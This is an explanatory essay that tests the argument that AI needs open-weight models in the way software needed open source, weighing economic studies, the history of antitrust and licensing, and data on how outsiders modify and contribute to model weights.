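# Is open access to AI models necessary for a thriving ecosystem? The argument from open-source software

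## What is the argument, and what does "open" mean for an AI model?

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output, so that anyone can download and run it. Others keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about how much the field needs developers to publish weights. Supporters of open models often argue from the history of open-source software, whose source code anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose.

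The best-known recent version of that argument is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It was published on July 24, 2026, while officials in Washington were debating restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counted about 25 signatories on the first day, including the chip maker Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, 2026, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*). Microsoft closed the list at more than 270 names. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not sign and published its own position three days after the letter (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

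Axios suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs a model, so every additional model helps its business, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn revenue from models that only they hold. OpenAI's signature fits that pattern poorly. The signatories' interests also do not determine whether their reasoning is sound.

### The reasoning, step by step

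The signatories begin in the 1980s. At that time, they write, most people believed that software would advance only if companies kept tight control over their code, and the early open-source developers challenged that belief. Open-source software now supports most of the internet and underlies systems at the largest technology companies and in the US military. The United States, they continue, faces "a similar choice" with AI. Written out in full, the argument runs:

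1. Software thrived because its code was open.
2. If development had stayed closed, software would have been stunted.
3. AI models are like software in the respects that made openness matter.
4. So AI needs open models in order to thrive.

The signatories assert step 1, leave readers to infer most of step 2, and address step 3 only with the word "similar". Their conclusion is also weaker than step 4. They call open-weight models "an important part" of the foundation for a strong ecosystem, but a part can be important without being necessary. Microsoft overstated this on the web page where it collected signatures, describing the letter as stating that open-weight models are "crucial".

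The success of open-source software refutes the old belief that progress required closed control, but it doesn't show that progress required openness. Software might have advanced well enough under either arrangement. The argument relies on step 2 alone to rule this out, and step 2 is about a past that nobody observed.

The letter also contains arguments that don't depend on the comparison with software. The signatories argue that start-ups and universities can build on an open-weight model without training one from scratch or paying the prices of the most capable models for every task. They also argue that competition spreads from model developers to chips, cloud services and applications, and that customers avoid being locked in to one provider and keep control of their data. Finally, they claim that openness improves security.

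Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had drawn the parallel two years earlier. His July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* recalled that large technology companies once each developed their own closed version of the Unix operating system, until the open-source system Linux overtook them. He wrote that developers first adopted Linux because they could modify it and it cost less, and that it later became more advanced and more secure than its closed rivals. He expected AI to develop in a similar way. One can accept this forecast about which product wins and still think that computing would have kept improving under closed Unix, only more slowly or at a higher price.

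Meta's practice has since shifted. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. By August Zuckerberg was advocating open source again, with a 6,500-word essay and a family of small open models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*. In October Meta released the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark Open, but it is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder to itself, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

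David Siegel, a computer scientist who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, gives a fuller version of the argument in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (Siegel, 2026). In the 1980s, he writes, his office at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was next to that of Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. Siegel held the conventional view that software needed proprietary control. Stallman eventually persuaded him that software is a body of knowledge, and that bodies of knowledge grow stronger when people share them. Siegel points to GCC, the program Stallman wrote to translate source code into machine language, which thousands of others then improved. He also says that a generation of engineers learned their trade by reading open code.

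Siegel then states step 3 as "AI is software" and warns that AI is increasingly closed. His claim about the past is stronger than the letter's, since he calls open source "load-bearing", but his demand is more modest. He writes that proprietary software has its place and that the closed AI companies "should not be the only option". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took the same position when he shared the letter, saying in the post that Lichtenberg quotes that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier. The dispute is therefore about what would happen to an AI ecosystem with only closed models, rather than whether closed models should exist.

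### How a model is made and used

Whether AI is software in the relevant sense depends on what a model consists of. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next word fragment. A program picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Before training, the weights are random and the model outputs gibberish. The training program takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If w stands for all the weights and L(w) for the error on the training data, each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small number that sets the size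 of the step. After many such steps, developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts.

A developer can publish a model's weights, which are the output of training, and withhold the training data and training code. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads source code.

*Running* a model means computing outputs with the finished weights. It takes far less computing than training, but large models still need powerful hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. At one byte per weight, the file would be 816 gigabytes. Meta says the model can run on high-end Apple desktop computers.

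Most people never have a copy of a model's weights. They use an app, or their own program sends requests through an *API*, a paid connection to a model that someone else runs. The API's operator can log requests, refuse them, replace the model or end the service. Open-weight models are also available through APIs, but the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains that users can instead run them locally, paying only for hardware and electricity, or hire a company to host them. With a closed model, the developer decides who may offer it.

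Two further techniques come up throughout the debate. *Fine-tuning* continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, to specialise it or change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts. *Distillation* trains one model on the outputs of another. Nolan reported that Meta used it to make Muse Glimmer, its family of laptop-sized models, from the larger Muse Spark. Distillation requires only a model's outputs, so a company can distil a closed model through its API, with or without the owner's permission. The July letter defends the technique as a normal part of research and distinguishes it from unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models.

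### What counts as open

For software the standard is old and fairly settled. Under the Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?*, a program is free if its users have four freedoms:

- to run the program as they wish, for any purpose
- to study how it works and change it
- to redistribute copies
- to distribute copies of their modified versions.

To study or change a program, people need its source code, which the Foundation defines as the form they prefer for making changes. Deliberately scrambled code does not count. "Free" refers to liberty, not price, so anyone may sell copies, and a licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify. The Foundation, established in 1985, treats these freedoms as a matter of ethics. The Open Source Initiative followed in 1998 with the more practical argument that openness is a better way to build software (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).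 In practice, nearly the same programs meet both standards.

AI made the standard harder to apply, because it was unclear which form of a model people would prefer for making changes. The Open Source Initiative answered with its Open Source AI Definition, version 1.0. It keeps the freedoms to use, study, modify and share, and it asks a developer to provide three things:

- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including where to get whatever is publicly available or for sale.
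- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system.
- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, on terms that the Initiative approves.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release all their training data. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of medical records, which the law may allow developers to train on but not share. Some critics wanted all training data published, since without it nobody can fully reproduce or inspect a model. The Initiative replied that this rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 were among the models that passed. Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed because of missing components or restrictive terms.

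The same document contains a warning that bears on step 3. Open-source software has never had to come with an open compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program). The Initiative says it nevertheless requires training code for AI because compilers are standardised and training code is not. It adds that AI and software are such different domains that "drawing comparisons between them is rarely productive". The remark concerns a narrow point, but it matters because the Initiative maintains the definition of open source, and supporters of open models rely a good deal on the comparison with software.

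Between closed and fully open there is a range:

| | What the developer publishes | What other people can do | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No weights, only access through an app or API | Send requests, on the developer's terms | Claude (Anthropic) |
| Open-weight | The weights, usually with code to run them | Run, host and fine-tune the model, within its licence | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
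| Fully open | Weights, training code, and the data or a detailed account of it | All of that, and also rebuild the model or trace its behaviour to the data | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |

Some models don't fit neatly into one row. Lambert notes that Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. Licences also vary independently of what the developer publishes. Alibaba's Qwen models come with a standard open-source licence, but Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open do not. Companies that sell access to either of those two need a separate agreement above a revenue threshold of $20 million, and Muse Spark Open also has rules on acceptable use. A licence that limits what people may use a program for would fail the Foundation's first freedom. Much of this has not been tested in court.

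A fully open release mostly adds the ability to study the model. The Open Source Initiative describes an experiment in which researchers put new facts into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise some and forget others. The final weights alone would not have been enough, because the researchers needed the full dataset and copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

The meaning of "open" shifts within the argument. In steps 1 and 2 it describes source code that people can read, change and rebuild, but in the letter's conclusion it describes weights that people can download. Marcus objects in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that weights are only the product of the process, and that outsiders can investigate and improve an open-weight model far less than an open-source one. Siegel supports open models but agrees in substance, writing that most of what he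 values in open source depends on seeing how a model was built. He argues that a developer who releases only weights hands over "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain" and promises nothing about the next model. If he is right, the history of software supports fully open models much more directly than it supports the open-weight models that the July letter defends.

### "Necessary" and "thriving"

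An AI ecosystem consists of the developers, firms, researchers and users who build on models, and the tools they share. Saying that it needs openness can mean that it would fail without open models, in the sense that new firms would not get started or progress would stall. It can also mean only that the ecosystem would be worse off.

The two claims call for different evidence. A single ecosystem that clearly thrived on closed models alone would refute the claim that an ecosystem must fail without open ones. It would not refute the milder claim, because that ecosystem might have done better still with open models. Testing the milder claim requires an estimate of how much is lost without them. If the loss is small, it is accurate to say that openness helps but an exaggeration to say that it is necessary.

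Huang and Siegel also differ on how good open models need to be. Huang wants them at the frontier. Siegel thinks much of what the world needs does not require frontier models, and that open models can be useful without matching the scale of the largest closed ones.

"Thriving" is looser still. At least five measures are in use, often without anyone naming them:

- **Entry:** how many new firms start up and survive by building on models.
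- **Variety:** how many different models and products exist, including ones for small languages and specialist trades.
- **Price:** what it costs to get a given task done.
- **Research:** what people outside the leading companies can study, test and publish.
- **Control:** whether users can keep a model, alter it and move it elsewhere.

Competition among closed developers could lower prices and let thousands of firms start up, while outside researchers still learned little about how the models work.

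Control differs from the other four because a closed model can offer only a limited amount of it, however cheap or capable it becomes. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, but says the drawback is that nobody can then keep it from criminals. If thriving includes that kind of ownership, open weights are necessary by definition, whatever the evidence about firms or prices. The July letter comes close to defining thriving this way by setting the goal as "a strong, open ecosystem". Evidence can test the claim that open access is necessary only if a closed ecosystem could in principle achieve the goal.

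## Would software have stalled if development had stayed closed?

The analyst firm RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that the makers of the first mainframe computers freely shared the source code of their operating systems with customers. More than a decade passed before anyone thought of selling software apart from the hardware. Companies later closed their code, and programmers eventually reopened much of it. The industry has therefore never had a period of only closed software, so any description of one has to rely on partial cases. Those cases suggest that software would have advanced more slowly, with fewer companies setting the terms, but would not have stalled.

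### From shared code to closed code and back

IBM announced in 1969 that it would charge separately for software. That year, researchers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, began work on the Unix operating system. A 1956 antitrust settlement barred AT&T from any business outside telecommunications, so it did not market Unix as a product. It licensed Unix to universities for small fees and included the source code. Many licence holders shared their changes, although the proprietary licence allowed them to share only with other licence holders. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, added so much that their version, the Berkeley Software Distribution (BSD), became a system in its own right.

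The publisher Tim O'Reilly, who worked with Unix in the years that followed, writes that its design allowed it to succeed as a collaborative project even though AT&T's licence was proprietary. Unix consisted of small programs with standard connections between them, so anyone could write another one that fitted. He contrasts it with OpenOffice, a large office suite with an open licence that never attracted much of a community because outsiders found no easy place to add to it. Unix is an awkward case for both sides of the argument because it was closed by the Free Software Foundation's standard, yet its users studied, changed and shared the code much as open-source developers do now.

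The break-up of AT&T in 1984 freed the company to sell software, and it tightened its licensing terms. The year before, Richard Stallman had announced GNU, a project to write a complete Unix-like system that anyone could use and change. Its compiler, GCC, appeared in 1987. In 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released Linux, which supplied the system's missing core. Berkeley's programmers meanwhile replaced most of AT&T's remaining code in BSD, and a lawsuit over the rest was settled in 1994.

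O'Reilly recalls that in 1995 journalists were asking whether Netscape or Microsoft would control the web. Both companies were racing to build every feature into their own web servers, the programs that send pages to readers' browsers. The developers of Apache, an open-source server, kept theirs small and let anyone add an extension without asking permission. Within a few years, Apache was by far the most popular web server.

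From then on closed and open code grew together, often inside the same product. Apple built its Mac and iPhone systems on Darwin, a published core that includes BSD code, and kept the layers above it closed. Google's Android combines the Linux core and other open code with Google's own closed apps. *How open is open enough* (2003) describes three established computer vendors that were already mixing open code with proprietary control. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, describes a similar move toward open source among its old opponents. Microsoft, once openly hostile, began supporting Linux on its cloud service, Amazon built a cloud business around open programs it didn't own, and Oracle bought the developer of MySQL, an open rival to its main database.

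Because closed products contain free components, it is hard to say how software would have developed without open code. One would have to remove those components as well as the open products, and then guess what companies would have replaced them with.

### What it would cost to replace the code

*The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates that open-source software would cost $8.8 trillion to replace. Supporters of open source often quote this figure. The paper uses replacement cost because economists usually value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold, which doesn't work for free code.

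The calculation starts with the number of lines of code in each widely used package. A standard model called COCOMO II converts lines of code into working time, and wage data convert that time into money. Nagle (2019) gives a small example in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*. The model estimates that 49,569 lines of code take 215 person-months of work, which costs $1.66 million at a typical American programmer's pay of $7,735 a month.

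Writing every open-source package once would cost $4.15 billion. If every firm had to write its own copy of each package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion. The second figure is about 2,100 times the first, so the average package, weighted by how much it would cost to write, is used by about 2,100 firms. According to The Decoder, the researchers counted these firms using a census of open code inside companies' products and data on the open code behind their websites.

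The estimate in the trillions therefore depends on the assumption that each firm would write its own replacement for the free code. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that firms would mostly buy software instead. He points to an appendix in the original paper, where the estimate under that assumption is much smaller.

| If open-source software vanished | Estimated cost |
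|---|---|
| Someone writes each package once and everyone shares it | $4.15 billion |
| Every firm writes its own copy of each package it uses | $8.8 trillion |
| One firm writes each package and sells it to the others | $177 million |

The researchers estimate that companies spent $3.4 trillion on software in 2020 and conclude that this spending would have been 3.5 times as high without open source. Whitacre replies that, based on the appendix figure, spending would hardly have changed.

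He is right about the main assumption, but $177 million is too low to be the full cost. It is less than a twentieth of the study's estimate for writing the code once, and unless it represents a single year's sales, no company would write software to sell at such a loss. The realistic cost is somewhere between billions and trillions of dollars, depending on competition. Sellers with rivals would have to price close to their costs and spread those costs over many customers, while a seller without rivals could charge each customer almost as much as that customer would spend writing the program itself. The study doesn't show which of these markets would have developed. Its estimates also vary considerably with the assumptions. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the larger figure.

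These sums price existing code rather than measure lost innovation. Most of that code might have existed in some form anyway, because firms could have bought it from a vendor, paid for it jointly or agreed on a common standard. If firms had faced a bill of $8.8 trillion, more than twice what they spent on all other software, many would have done without the code. The calculation also leaves out losses, such as start-ups that would never have opened because they couldn't afford a database, and engineers who would never have learned the trade without open code. Siegel counts such learning among the main benefits of openness. *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source* notes that the researchers also left out operating systems, so Linux is missing.

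In a Linux Foundation survey that Wladawsky-Berger describes, with 567 usable responses, organisations put the benefits of using open source at 4.8 times the costs. But they were comparing it with today's alternatives. Without open source, closed products might be better or cheaper, or they might be worse and more expensive. To learn how open access affects innovation, we need a case in which access to technology changed while other things stayed much the same.

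### A French purchasing rule

In September 2012, France's prime minister issued Circulaire 5608, which told government departments to favour open-source software when they bought or overhauled their systems, in order to save money. Nagle used the rule to test whether more demand for open source leads to more open-source activity, and whether the country as a whole gains from it.

He counted contributions to open-source projects on GitHub, the largest site for such projects, from 2009 to 2016. His method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in France with the change over the same years in 20 other European countries:

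effect = (France after − France before) − (others after − others before)

By this measure, the rule led to about 50,000 extra contributions a month. Nagle also built a "synthetic France" from a weighted mix of other countries. Before the rule, it had 20,659 contributions a month, compared with 20,656 in the real France, and afterwards it fell behind. Italy had passed a very similar law a month earlier but then ignored it, and contributions there did not rise measurably. A wider trend that caused both the French rule and the French increase should have raised contributions in Italy too.

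Nagle estimated that the rule brought in at least 883 first-time contributors a year, and that one new technology start-up followed for every 21 to 38 of them, or 23 to 42 extra start-ups a year. A business database listed 229 new ones in France in 2012, and Nagle gives the increase as 9% to 18%.

The study's evidence on start-ups and jobs is weaker than its evidence on contributions. The Italian comparison covers contributions but not start-ups, so it can't rule out other reasons why French founders did well after 2012. Obvious ones include Bpifrance, a French public investment bank created at the end of that year, and La French Tech, a national start-up programme launched in 2013. The employment estimates also call for caution, because they imply that each new contributor on GitHub led to between 48 and 102 additional jobs in information technology. Nagle replies that GitHub captures only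 a small part of the new activity. That may be so, but estimates this large could equally result from the method picking up French growth from other sources.

A study of many countries by Wright, Nagle and Greenstein is consistent with the French one. It found that 1% more open-source contributions from a country goes with 0.2% to 0.4% more technology start-ups, according to the Open Logistics Foundation. The link was strongest in richer countries with better-educated populations, which suggests that free code helps most where people already have the skills and money to use it. Nagle worked on all three studies. His author page for the French paper lists the Linux Foundation among his affiliations, and the foundation sponsored the valuation study. The results are still worth considering, but evidence from researchers with no such tie would strengthen them.

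Even if the French estimates are right, they measure the effect of adding a little open source in a country that already had a great deal. French founders could use Linux and Apache both before and after 2012, and they could buy closed software throughout. The study supports the claim that openness helps, but it doesn't show what would happen if all the open code were gone.

### The Bell decree

The 1956 settlement that kept AT&T out of the software business also gave economists a natural experiment in forced access. The US government had sued AT&T in 1949 for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, and wanted to break up its group of companies, known as the Bell System. After the Defense Department lobbied against a breakup, the settlement, or consent decree, left the group whole but required AT&T to license all its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents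 made up 1.3% of all unexpired US patents and covered inventions as varied as the transistor and the solar cell.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how much other inventors built on Bell's patents. Because a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, the researchers counted other companies' citations to Bell's patents and compared them with citations to similar patents that Bell did not own. In the first five years after the decree, follow-on inventions rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. Young companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their follow-on inventions rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies. Bell built less on its own patents after the decree, but the drop was too small to cancel the gain.

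The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's manufacturing arm made more than 90% of American telephone equipment and sold it mainly to Bell's own operating companies, which refused to connect telephones made by other companies. Competitors could now use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell to. In other industries, Bell owned patents but did not compete, so newcomers could turn those patents into products. Watzinger and colleagues confirmed both the lasting increase and its absence in telecommunications in the version they published in 2020.

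Bell's patents resemble closed code in that one company could decide who built on them. But patents are public, so engineers could already read how Bell's inventions worked, and the decree added only permission to use them. A company that keeps its source code secret withholds the knowledge too, so opening code might achieve more than opening patents did. Other studies that Watzinger and colleagues cite found effects ranging from none, for patents on genes, to 50%, for patents struck down in court. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly that could count on a return on its investments. A company that depends on selling its technology might cut back on research if it had to give the results away.

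Whether software needed openness depends on the size of openness's effect as much as its direction. Other companies were already citing Bell's patents and building on its inventions before 1956, under the old terms. Free access then raised the citation rate by about a sixth overall and by about a third for small companies. These gains were substantial, but the industry was already making progress.

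The transistor shows more precisely which kind of access mattered. Bell began licensing its transistor patents in 1952, four years before the decree, to any company that paid a standard fee of $25,000 (roughly $300,000 today). Licensees also received training. *Fostering the diffusion of general purpose technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) found that the number of inventions building on these patents jumped after 1952 but did not rise further when the patents became free in 1956. The version published two years later credits the training along with the licences.

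Masaru Ibuka, for example, bought a transistor licence for Sony, then a small, struggling company. By 1957 Sony had brought out a pocket radio that sold over 1.5 million units. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors in the ten-day course that came with a licence.

Licensing the transistor patents to anyone at a known price was enough to start an industry, which is the strongest evidence against the view that access has to be free. The evidence is weaker for software, though. Making transistors required a factory, so anyone able to use the patents could probably find $25,000, but writing software requires only a computer. Torvalds was a student when he wrote Linux, and a fee that Sony could just about afford would have kept him out.

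### Closed platforms with large ecosystems

Parts of the software industry also grew on paid or controlled access. Microsoft kept the source code of Windows secret but documented the interfaces other programs could use, and a vast number of companies sold Windows software. In 2008, Apple opened the iPhone to outside developers through a store where it approves every app and takes a commission on many sales. Both ecosystems have thrived by the measures of entry and variety. In 2003, *How open is open enough* concluded that the most successful computing platforms had belonged to companies that controlled their development and kept the rewards.

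The owner of a computing platform can open it by letting outsiders build on it or by giving up control of it. Boudreau (2010), in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, studied both approaches in 21 handheld computer systems, the forerunners of smartphones, between 1990 and 2004. Where owners gave outside hardware makers more access, new devices appeared up to five times as fast. In *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance*, Boudreau found that the most successful owners mostly opened up to outside developers while still coordinating the whole system themselves. He also reported in *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?* that tight control had an advantage for innovations that required changes throughout a system. An owner who keeps the code closed can therefore still bring about much of what supporters credit to open source, provided it lets outsiders build on the platform.

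Supporters of open source have a good reply to the iPhone example. As Nagle points out, Apple's system is built on open-source software, and so are most of the tools for handling large amounts of data. iPhone apps also depend on the internet, whose basic protocols anyone may implement. Without these, Apple would have had to buy or write much more software before it could sell a phone. This is what Siegel means by calling open source "load-bearing".

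The reply works less well for Windows. Personal computers had a thriving software trade in the 1980s, before Linux or Apache existed, and most of it ran on Microsoft's closed systems. That trade did depend on standards, since many manufacturers built machines that could run the same programs. But unlike open source, a standard lets each maker keep its code secret, because it fixes only how products connect. Open internet standards would have allowed closed web servers and closed browsers to work together, and Netscape and Microsoft were largely selling such products for a while in the 1990s.

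Without Apache, the web would still have had servers, because two companies were already competing to supply them. They would probably have cost more, and their makers would have decided which extensions to allow. O'Reilly argues that this would have done real damage. He says open source allowed Google and Amazon to grow outside Microsoft's control, because they could build on a base that no single company owned. Bob Young, the founder of the Linux company Red Hat, told him that Red Hat was really selling its customers control.

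Taboga adds two effects of open software that a count of apps or start-ups would miss. Free web servers made websites cheaper to run, and the resulting growth increased demand for closed products such as databases and cloud services. Open alternatives also put constant pressure on closed developers to improve. If he is right, closed platforms owe some of their success to open rivals, so the success of Windows and the iPhone doesn't show how an all-closed industry would have performed. But closed companies can also put pressure on one another, as Netscape and Microsoft did, so open source is needed for that pressure only where competition between them is weak.

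### Which version of the premise survives

The argument for open AI models depends on the claim that openness was indispensable to software, which is its least well supported premise. Unix spread under a proprietary licence, the personal computer industry grew up on closed systems, and inventors kept building on Bell's patents while Bell still charged for them. Nobody has seen all open code removed at once, so it can't be ruled out that this would have done far more harm than these cases suggest. But that uncertainty doesn't show that openness was indispensable.

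The claim that openness sped up software's progress has much better support. The Bell study found a clear effect on invention, concentrated among small and new companies, and the French study also suggests that openness helped, though with less certainty. How much faster software as a whole advanced remains unknown. Extrapolating from one country's start-ups or one company's patents to an entire industry would be guesswork, and the $8.8 trillion figure doesn't measure the speed of progress.

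If anything was necessary, it was access on terms that newcomers could meet. Bell's $25,000 transistor licence, AT&T's cheap university licences for Unix and Microsoft's published interfaces all provided it without being open source. Price was only part of why such access worked. Bell also offered its licence to everyone on the same terms and taught buyers how to use the technology. Even free access failed where the company granting it also controlled the market in which newcomers would have had to sell.

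## Can people build on model weights as they build on source code?

The third step of the argument is that AI models are like software in the respects that made openness matter. Open code helped software develop in six main ways. Programmers could read it, change it, send their changes back to the original project, split off their own version (a *fork*), reuse parts of it in other programs, and copy it at almost no cost. People can do some of these things with downloadable weights, though usually in a weaker form, and they almost never send changes back.

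### The case that weights only allow tinkering

*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that people who have a model's weights but not its training data can tinker with the model but can't truly contribute to it or fork it.

They use Linux as their example of contribution. Intel and AMD write the code that makes Linux run well on their chips and submit it through *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and merge. Everyone else who uses Linux on those chips benefits. Nobody can confidently propose an improvement to a model, they argue, without knowing how it would affect the model's behaviour, and finding that out requires experiments with the training data.

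Their example of a fork is Apple's Darwin, which Apple could build from existing open code because it had the source as well as the finished programs. But they write that nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into a rival to Llama 3. Training compresses the data and loses much of it, so outsiders can't recover the data from the weights, just as they can't recover the ingredients from a baked cake.

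The same three scholars widened the case in a 2026 law review article. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, give three reasons why open-source software is a poor guide to AI:

- Openness in software mostly concerns source code, while an AI system has eight components, including data, computing power and human labour, and each can be open or closed to a different degree.
- Open-source software grew out of a belief that sharing serves the public, while companies often release models for commercial advantage.
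- Programmers can open their own code, but chip makers, data owners and even electricity companies influence what anyone can do with a model.

The contrast in motives is the weakest of these three reasons. The article itself cites a 2020 survey in which 48.7% of open-source contributors said their employers paid them for the work, and Intel and AMD improve Linux because they want to sell chips. A company's motives affect whether it will keep releasing models, but not how easily people can modify the weights it has already released. The other two reasons matter more because someone with the weights may still lack the data or computing power to change them much.

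### Reading and changing a model

A programmer can read source code and follow what each line does, but nobody can read model weights this way or learn from them how to build a model.

People can learn from a model's *architecture*, the plan for how the weights fit together and in what order the calculations run. Meta's paper on Llama 3, published in July 2024, gives the number and size of the layers in each model, which outsiders need to know to run the weights at all. Nobel and colleagues were wrong when they wrote that October that Meta had not disclosed the architecture of the Llama models, though they were right that it had withheld the training data.

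Developers also borrow one another's architectures. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka compares ten open-weight designs from January and February 2026 and describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 as a "DeepSeek-like" model on a larger scale. In this respect, AI developers learn from each other's releases much as programmers learn from open code.

Nobel and colleagues also wrote that nobody can switch to a new architecture with the weights alone. Their example was a developer who adapts a chat model to medical diagnosis and wants a design that better follows a patient's history over time. A complete change of design generally means starting again, but smaller changes are possible. In August 2024 Nvidia removed parts of an 8-billion-weight Llama model and retrained the rest, producing a model about half the size. Nvidia used its own data because it didn't have Meta's. Medical diagnosis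 also doesn't seem to require a new design. According to the 2026 article, Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital.

Changing a model's behaviour is much easier than changing its architecture. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, so the result is a file as large as the original. An *adapter* is a cheaper alternative that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. Suppose one layer's weights form a table W with d rows and k columns. The most common type of adapter learns two much thinner tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the model then computes with

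W + BA

in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W contains about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter only 131,072, or less than 1% as many. Someone can train the adapter on modest hardware and share it as a small file, and anyone who already has the original model can add it.

Developers can also make deeper changes by continuing the original training on a large amount of new text. Each training step starts from the current weights, so it doesn't matter who did the earlier steps. A group led by the Swiss university EPFL produced a model called Meditron by continuing to train Llama 2 on medical papers and guidelines.

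### Sending changes back

The main difference from software is what happens to a change after someone makes it. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, compared 1,440,527 model repositories on Hugging Face with 1,428,792 software repositories on GitHub. A repository is a project's shared folder and its history, and each saved change is a *commit*. The software repositories had an average of 1,464 commits, compared with 11 for the model repositories.

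A few enormous projects inflate the software average, but the median software repository still had 24 commits, compared with 2 for the median model. The software sample was also more popular, with a median of 16 stars (GitHub's version of likes), and the median model had no likes. But popularity doesn't account for the gap, because the 10,000 most popular software repositories in the study had 23.6 million commits in total, while the 10,000 most popular models had 212,085.

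Ye and Zhou also checked who made the changes. For models published by organisations, 79.6% of the people who made commits belonged to the organisation and 19.4% worked for Hugging Face, which leaves about 1% from outside. They couldn't repeat the count on GitHub, which hides many memberships, but they cite an earlier study in which outsiders made 56.7% of the commits to company-owned software projects. The contrast is very large, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the earlier one is a share of commits and theirs is a share of people.

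Outsiders do take part in discussions about models. Only 9% of the people in those discussions belonged to the publishing organisation. They talk about different things from software users, though. On GitHub, 42.7% of the threads reported bugs and 28.2% suggested improvements. On Hugging Face, 40.0% dealt with problems in using the model and 22.3% with how well it performed. (Ye and Zhou had an AI model label the threads and checked 100 of the labels by hand.)

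To find out why, they interviewed ten people who had worked on both open software and open models. The interviewees gave several reasons:

- A reviewer can't see what a contributor has changed, because weights have no readable lines to compare.
- A project can't give one layer of a model to one team and the next layer to another, since all the layers work together.
- Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same result, so contributors struggle to confirm each other's improvements.
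- Developers keep their best training data to themselves.
- Training and testing can cost more than any individual could pay. One interviewee's company had invested over $500 million in the previous year, 70% of it in computing.

Ten people can't speak for the whole field, but most of these obstacles follow from how models work. Publishing the training data would remove only one of them, so Nobel and colleagues put too much weight on data as the reason outsiders don't contribute.

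The study also misses some collaboration. One interviewee described GitHub as a workshop and sites like Hugging Face as mainly registries for finished models, so developers may do much of their joint work elsewhere. And when outsiders improve a model, they usually publish the result as a new model, which doesn't count as a contribution to the original.

### Forks and reusable parts

Hugging Face calls these new models *derivatives*. By August 2026 the site listed 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. People were adding about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. By the end of November the Qwen total had passed 170,000, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

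Alibaba gave a much higher figure of more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* pointed out the discrepancy. Alibaba's own model-sharing site may account for part of the difference, but outsiders can check the Hugging Face count more easily.

Most derivatives are small changes. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on Hugging Face, sorts 134,553 Qwen derivatives by type:

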